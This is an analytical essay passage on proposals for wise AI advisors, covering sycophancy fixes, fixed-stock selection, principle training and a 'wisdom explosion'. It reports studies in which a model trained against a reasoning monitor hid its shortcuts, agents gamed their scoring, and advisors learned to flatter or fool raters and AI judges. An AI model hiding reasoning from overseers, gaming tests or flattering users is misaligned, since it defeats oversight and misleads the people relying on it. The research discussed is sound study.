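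In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisors more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final decisions about donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice. The researchers also warn that attitudes a model expresses in isolation may not carry over to its conversations. According to the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* (2026), a team led by psychologists has proposed benchmarks for wise reasoning. A benchmark for advisors would also have to follow the user's decision, at least long enough to see whether the advice changed it.

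### Leong's proposed fixes

Leong suggests several ways to make the direct approach safer and thinks the best version would use all of them. The first is to filter the base model's training text aggressively. Removing examples of flattery and manipulation might make both less likely at the start. But the later training on ratings can reintroduce flattery, and an advisor trained on few examples of manipulation may fail to detect when the rival lab's promise to wait is a trick.

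Weight averaging means fine-tuning several copies of the model and averaging their internal numbers, or weights. This partly cancels out oddities that differ between copies but keeps whatever they share. If every copy learned from raters who liked agreement, the averaged model will also be biased toward agreement. The method is therefore better suited to correcting accidents of training than bias in the ratings. Leong expects it to work better for imitation, where the average of several models is more likely to be close to the ideal one.

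A second model could act as a critic that comments on each answer and points out flattery or manipulation. In the lab's case, it might note that the advisor never mentioned the ambiguous test. The developer could train the critic on examples or give it rules. Training it on ordinary ratings would be risky, because participants in the donation study rated more sycophantic advisors, human and AI, as less manipulative. Paired questions are a better source of examples. The developer asks about the release twice with the same facts, once as someone eager to release and once as someone eager to wait. If the recommendation changes to match what the user wants, the developer has a clear example of sycophancy for the critic without having to decide which recommendation was wise.

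Two further proposals could use the same pairs. While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations or latents. A classifier can learn which patterns in them accompany sycophantic answers and flag those patterns when they appear. An activation vector can change the answer itself. The developer subtracts the average activations for candid answers from those for sycophantic ones, which gives a direction v, and then replaces the model's activations h with h − cv as it writes. The strength c must be high enough to remove the flattery, but setting it too high may make the advisor contradict a lab head who is right.

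How developers use such detectors matters as much as how accurate they are. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized a model for writing about taking shortcuts in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

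An advisor trained against a sycophancy detector could similarly learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses. It is safer to keep the detector out of the training reward and use it to warn users or hold back answers. Developers can still greatly reduce bad behaviour that they can check for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests by the AI security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A tester can see that an agent has tampered with a scorer, but it is much harder to see that an advisor has left out the most important consideration.

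Leong's last proposal, self-consistency training, is meant to reduce the contradictions from using many raters. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) had models argue 156 moral dilemmas from classic books, using five ethical frameworks. Each dilemma was between two duties that nobody could fulfil together. Training on self-assigned rewards made the models more decisive but also easier to sway. An advisor that sounds decisive but gives in when the user pushes back would be poorly suited to advising a determined lab head.

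Combining all the fixes is sensible, since each may catch something the others miss. But most of them target flattery and manipulation, and an advisor that does neither can still give foolish advice if its raters shared a mistaken view of the problem.

### What a fixed stock gains and loses

The scattergun approach limits the damage by having the model choose from a fixed set of items. The model cannot invent a false fact about the safety test or write a speech that plays on the lab head's pride. People can also read all 1,000 items before anyone uses the system, which is impossible with freely written advice.

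Mathematically, a model that shows one of N items can have a KL divergence of at most ln N from choosing at random. For 1,000 items that is about 6.9, or d ≈ 2.6, just short of the peak in the earlier illustration. If the model shows five items in a chosen order, the maximum rises to about 34.5, or d ≈ 5.9, well past the peak. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found that different methods use up KL divergence at very different rates. They also found that over-optimization occurs even when a system only picks the highest-scoring of several finished answers, so limiting a system to selection does not prevent it.

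Selection can also mislead people when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover the rule behind sets of numbers. Genuine examples chosen to fit a person's guess can make that person more confident in a wrong rule, and users of an ordinary GPT model grew more confident over three rounds. A scattergun advisor whose users reward encouragement could have the same effect by showing the head of the lab five true stories about companies that moved fast and succeeded. Leong accepts that some danger remains and compares it to the danger of a model choosing which simulated wise person the user hears from.

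Choosing from a fixed set makes the advice less useful, because the items are disconnected, come from different outlooks and may not cover a new kind of problem. A developer could favor items that agree with those already shown, or label each with the situations it suits, but Leong expects only modest gains from either. Adding a language model to explain how a saying applies would help much more. But its explanations would be free text again, and if training pushed the model hard towards high ratings, the developer might as well have chosen the direct approach.

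This is why Leong would have a safe LLM write the notes, though the evidence that smaller or less heavily trained models are safer is uneven. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both models are very small by current standards, and the experiment did not test for deliberate deception, but it gives no reason to expect a model to be safer just because it is smaller. There is better support for stopping the training on ratings early, since quality falls only after the peak. A developer could therefore use a capable model for the notes and keep user ratings out of its training. Under "measure twice, cut once", the model might write that the proverb applies only if two more months of testing would settle the ambiguous result, and suggest that the head of the lab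 ask the safety team whether the extra testing would do so.

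## Teaching principles of wisdom, and whether wisdom could improve itself

The principled approach begins with research on wisdom, which a team would turn into written principles for an AI advisor to follow. One principle might be to give extra weight to irreversible losses. If the head of an AI lab asked whether to delay a model's release, the advisor would first ask whether the lab could withdraw the model if something went wrong. If people could download and keep copies, the advisor would recommend two more months of tests, provided the tests could reveal the danger.

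Leong thinks an advisor based on a complete theory of wisdom would give the most coherent advice and might also apply best to unfamiliar cases. But Leong doesn't expect anyone to produce such a theory, because wisdom takes too many forms. A person could spend a lifetime studying it, and nobody could describe all of it without having lived through a huge variety of situations. Leong guesses that a team would never come close to finishing, even by its own standards, and would struggle even with fifty years.

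### Why a partial theory would have blind spots

Leong thinks research on wisdom would have to pass through several paradigms, each exposing massive blind spots in the one before. For example, a team that draws its first principles from the software industry might conclude that a company should release early, learn from users and fix what breaks. That is good advice for a photo app, but if a model could help someone build a weapon, the fix would come too late. Later researchers might add a principle about irreversible harm but still treat the lab as if it acted alone, until someone pointed out that a rival would respond.

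This is a strong argument against expecting a complete theory, but a weaker one against building a useful advisor. Doctors treat patients well with incomplete theories, partly because they know many of the cases in which those theories fail. AI could also speed up the search for blind spots. A model can compare a proposed principle with thousands of historical decisions in a day, and Leong suggests that simulations of wise people could help find the principles. But nobody can speed up the results of decisions about a new technology, and such decisions have few close historical precedents. A partial theory is therefore most useful if it helps an advisor notice when a case lies outside it.

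### Wisdom as the management of one's own thinking

*Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in psychology and computer science, proposes a theory with this aim. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, meaning those that calculation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because it is unlike earlier problems. The release decision has all three features, since lost sales and public danger share no common scale, nobody knows everything that users will try, and the model can do things that earlier models could not.

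People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores, which Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. They use metacognition to find the information these strategies need, choose between strategies when they conflict, as they often do, and check whether the result makes sense. In one of the team's examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. Besides her medical knowledge, she needs to recognize what she doesn't know and who does.

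Johnson and colleagues name six metacognitive skills that matter most for wisdom. An advisor could apply each of them to the release:

| Skill | Meaning | In the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does not know | Say that nobody has explained the ambiguous test result |
| Epistemic deference | Deferring to people who know more | Ask the engineer who ran the test before interpreting it |
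| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways events could unfold | Plan for a rival that releases early and for one that waits |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how a case resembles and differs from others | Ask whether earlier releases, which the lab could fix, are a fair comparison |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view | Consult outside testers and people whom the model could harm |
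| Viewpoint balancing | Recognizing and combining different interests | Weigh the lab's lost sales against the risk to the public |

These skills avoid some of the blind spots that worry Leong, because they guide how an advisor examines a case without dictating the conclusion. But this also means that two advisors could go through the whole table, weigh the public's safety differently, and recommend opposite things. Metacognition helps people act well on their values but does not supply the values. Johnson and colleagues report that people with these skills care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might too. One possible reason they give for the link in people is that cooperation benefits someone who has a reputation to protect and will meet the same partners again. An AI may not be in that position, so the finding is weak evidence about machines.

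The theory supports Leong on one point. Johnson and colleagues think that trying to write down every wise rule of thumb will probably fail, as it did for the rule-based "expert systems" of earlier AI research. They would rather let models learn such rules from experience and from other people. A developer could then write principles only for the metacognitive part, which is much shorter. This is probably the most practical form of the principled approach, and starting it would take far less than fifty years of research.

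### How the principles get into the model

A developer with a good list of principles still has to make a model follow them. Leong suspects that inserting them directly is "basically impossible". People could instead rate how well the model follows the principles. Leong considers this much safer than rating wisdom itself, but it may still give the model too much opportunity to learn to fool its raters.

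Ratings of this kind are easier to give. A rater may not know whether the lab should release the model but can see whether the advisor considered the rival's response. But the advisor may learn to satisfy a checklist. If raters reward humility, it may add "I could be wrong" to every answer, including those it has good reason to be sure of. According to Johnson and colleagues, this problem arises because training usually scores a model's output and not its reasoning, so an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons.

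They suggest two remedies. A developer could first train the model to recognize which strategy a case calls for, then to carry it out. Or the model could state its strategy along with its answer and be rewarded only when both are right. In the lab's case, it would have to say that the test engineer knows more and also recommend asking the engineer before deciding, so admitting doubt would not be enough. But the stated strategy may not be the one the model used. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models give explanations that do not match how they reached their answers.

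But people need not supply all the ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles. It might compare two answers about the release and pick the one that better follows the principle "consider how others will respond". Training then favors the kind of answer it picks. Johnson and colleagues mention the method as a possible basis for AI systems that cross-examine one another. Because a model can do the rating, Leong's claim is too strong if it means that people must rate the model throughout training. People would still have to write the principles and check a sample of the judgments. Leong's underlying worry also still applies, because a model can learn to exploit an AI judge's errors as well as a person's, as it did in the over-optimization experiments by Gao and colleagues.

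Developers can also build some principles into the software around a model. Johnson and colleagues propose checkpoints that pause the system when its confidence drops below a set level and make it look for outside evidence. They also propose that a system track how reliable its sources are. A simple version gives each source a score of (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of times it was right in n cases. A testing firm that was right in eight of ten cases scores 0.75. If it is wrong in the next two cases, its score falls to 9/14, or about 0.64, and the system gives its next report less weight.

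Teaching a model principles of wisdom is a modest form of direct insertion, and it doesn't require anyone to rate the advice. It works for procedures, such as pausing or asking for a second opinion, but the model must still judge what the second opinion means. A score for a source's reliability also depends on someone finding out when the source was wrong, which may take years with advice about AI.

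Johnson and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, that current language models may not reach human-level metacognition however much they are trained. Such models produce text one piece at a time and have no separate process for planning ahead or looking back. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a model can partly reflect through its own text by writing a plan, criticizing it and revising it before giving an answer. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that even the simple prompt "could you be wrong?" leads models to bring up possible errors and biases.

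Leong considers two compromises. One is to train the model on the list of principles and use people's ratings to help it generate new ones for the gaps. This might need less reinforcement learning than the direct approach, though Leong notes that it isn't clear whether using less would be safer. The other is to limit the AI to picking the most relevant principles for the user, which is similar to the scattergun approach but with better sayings. The head of the lab might then read "ask who knows more" without learning whom to ask.

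### A seed that makes itself wiser

Since a full theory is out of reach, Leong would aim for just enough principles to build a seed, a system that can use them to become wiser. The lab's advisor might start with the six skills above, help the staff notice where its advice had gone wrong, and suggest a seventh skill. Its successor would start with all seven. If this continued, the result would be a wisdom explosion.

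The term is modelled on "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own abilities and so becomes better at improving them. Leong especially likes the idea of several organizations working on it together, since they could share the cost of developing a new field. The improvement would not have to continue forever. Leong suspects that saving the world may take more wisdom than humans have, but not much more.

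The argument depends first on the premise that wisdom makes it easier to gain more wisdom. Leong's reasons are that a wiser person can better tell good advice from bad and better see which assumptions to question. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first ability. Suppose the staff adopts changes to the advisor that look like improvements, but only a share p of them are. Each real improvement adds g to the advisor's wisdom, and each other change subtracts g. The average gain per change is then (2p − 1)g, which is 0.2g if p is 0.6 and zero if p is 0.5.

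The premise is plausible for people, who often learn more from good mentors once they have some judgment of their own. But an explosion also requires the effect to be strong. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points on some scale, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain approaches 10/(1 − r), which is 20 points for r = 0.5 and 100 for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Leong's definition allows r to be below 1, as long as the process levels off above the human range. Nobody has measured r for wisdom, and there is no agreed scale for doing so.

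The value of r may be low because an advisor on AI policy, unlike an AI learning mathematics, can't check many of its answers immediately to find out which changes helped. Leong concedes that known solutions and simulators make intelligence easier to train, but replies that developers can use similar tools for wisdom if they are more careful. For example, they could simulate a negotiation between the lab and its rival a thousand times. The advisor would learn to do well in the simulation, but whether that made it wiser about real rivals would depend on the designers' initial assumptions, and every round of improvement could leave an unwise assumption uncorrected.

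Leong thinks the minimum level of wisdom needed to start may not be high. The most important condition is that the people and the AI are not so attached to an ideology that they cannot escape it. This is sensible, but it is hard for a group to check whether it meets the condition, since ideological people rarely think they are ideological.

Leong's plan also lacks a method Leong trusts for training the seed, a problem that comes before any of these premises. Leong thinks inserting the principles directly is basically impossible and training on ratings is unlikely to go well. In assessing the direct approach, Leong adds that a wisdom explosion probably requires accepting some subjectivity rather than aiming for objectivity. That also counts against searching for general principles. It suggests a seed that starts from particular people's outlooks, which would bring the plan back to imitation.

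### Whether wisdom is safer to pursue than intelligence

Leong's larger argument is that AI labs should aim for a wisdom explosion instead of an intelligence explosion, which Leong expects to end in catastrophe. Powerful AI would spread through open-source releases, published research and espionage. Defenders would have to stop every attack, because attackers need to succeed only once. Everyone would race to stay ahead, which favors reckless actors because responsible ones need time to think. Governments would adapt too slowly.

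On this view, wise AI would be safer partly because a modest model might be enough, so work on it would do less to advance AI in general. A wisdom explosion might even become possible before an intelligence explosion does. In a note to the essay, Leong admits that o1, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, makes this less likely. It solved harder problems by reasoning longer before it answered, which suggested that further progress would depend more on computing power at the time of use. Good advice probably benefits from long reasoning too, because it takes computation to compare a dozen ways the rival might respond and to look for the flaw in each plan.

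Leong also expects reckless actors to be less interested in wisdom than in raw capability, and less able to get it. People are part of the system, so foolish operators would build a worse one, or would need more time or a stronger model. If they got a wise advisor anyway, they might not know what to ask it. They might also take its advice, realize they had been foolish, and hand the system to someone more responsible.

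The point about operators is the best of these, because a thief who copies the lab's advisor doesn't get the staff who know how to question it. But Leong acknowledges that this protection weakens as advisors improve, since a capable advisor can tell its user what to ask. The hope that reckless people will reform is much less convincing. The head of a reckless lab could accept the advisor's plan for beating a rival and ignore its suggestion to slow down.

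A more basic objection is that useful wisdom may just be capability. Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition would make AI more reliable, more flexible in new situations and better at anticipating its own failures. Even a reckless company would pay for those improvements. An advisor that can spot a hidden assumption in a lab's release plan could also spot one that is holding back the lab's next model.

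Leong came to share this worry, and in a later forum comment that links to the essay, listed two criticisms as deeply worrying. One is that such work might be "a key bottleneck for capabilities as well", so solving it would speed up AI. The other is that the plan would have been great in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but may now be too late.

Labs may also build wise advisors without a dedicated project. Good advice is valuable to customers, and simple prompts or software that makes a model look for missing considerations can already improve it. If labs would do the same work anyway, a dedicated project would add little, but it also wouldn't speed up AI much. The objections that such a project is redundant and that it speeds up AI therefore can't both fully apply to the same work.

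Which one applies probably depends on the kind of wisdom. Customers will pay for better planning and well-founded confidence, so labs have good reason to develop these. They have less reason to build an advisor that tells the customer to give up a profitable plan, considers people who aren't paying, or refuses to manipulate anyone. Leong expects persuasion without manipulation to help responsible actors win over irresponsible ones. A project focused on these neglected abilities would be less likely to speed up AI or duplicate work that labs will do anyway.

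Johnson and colleagues write that building wise AI would add risk if the world were halting AI progress. But companies are racing ahead without wise metacognition, and trying to build wise AI seems clearly preferable to them under those conditions. They also expect a "virtuous cycle" in which, for example, reliability makes cooperation easier and clear explanations help people catch mistakes. This is a more modest idea than a wisdom explosion, because good qualities can support one another without the system ever designing a wiser successor. The comparison with the status quo is fair only if work on wisdom does not also speed up the race, and Leong came to doubt that this condition holds.

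### Open questions and advisors for everyone

Leong has since treated the wisdom explosion as a question to investigate, asking whether the idea is coherent and whether real feedback is strong enough to drive it. Leong has also raised questions that would matter even if the answer were no. One is whether wisdom is mostly the absence of foolishness. If it is, a tool that catches terrible decisions before anyone acts on them might achieve much of the benefit, and developers could test it on decisions that turned out badly. Another is why current training makes models wise in some respects and unwise in others. A third is when a wise advisor would lead a reckless person to become responsible, which affects whether it is safe to give such advisors to everyone.

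Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, envisions giving wise AI advisors to everyone. Goldhaber's argument doesn't require a wisdom explosion. Goldhaber assumes that people trust their advisors, that the advisors deserve this trust because they reason well, and that the advisors share methods that let people and other advisors check their reasoning. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisors would say so, and people everywhere could coordinate in response to the warning. Goldhaber insists that developers must not build this conclusion into the advisors, because that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

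The lab and its rival show when this could work. Suppose each lab values the outcome at 4 if both wait and at 2 if both release. A lab that releases alone gets 3, and one that waits alone gets 0. Each lab then wants to wait if it expects the other to wait, and advisors that both trust could give them that confidence. Now suppose releasing alone is worth 5. Each lab then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so it would release even if it knew its rival would wait. Good advice isn't enough in that case, and the labs need an agreement they can verify and enforce. Goldhaber allows for this by having the advisors help design hardware and institutions for verification.

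Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt. People may be unable to tell whether policy advice is wise, AI companies have an incentive to make their advisors play down catastrophic risks, and building trustworthy advisors may take much longer than building clever ones. Goldhaber addresses Leong's question of how to evaluate wise AI by proposing tests for the reasoning habits people would want in an advisor, such as honesty and well-founded confidence. Researchers have done little to test whether a wise advisor would change a reckless user. In the scenarios, Goldhaber mostly assumes that people listen, but the head of the lab can always end the conversation and release the model.
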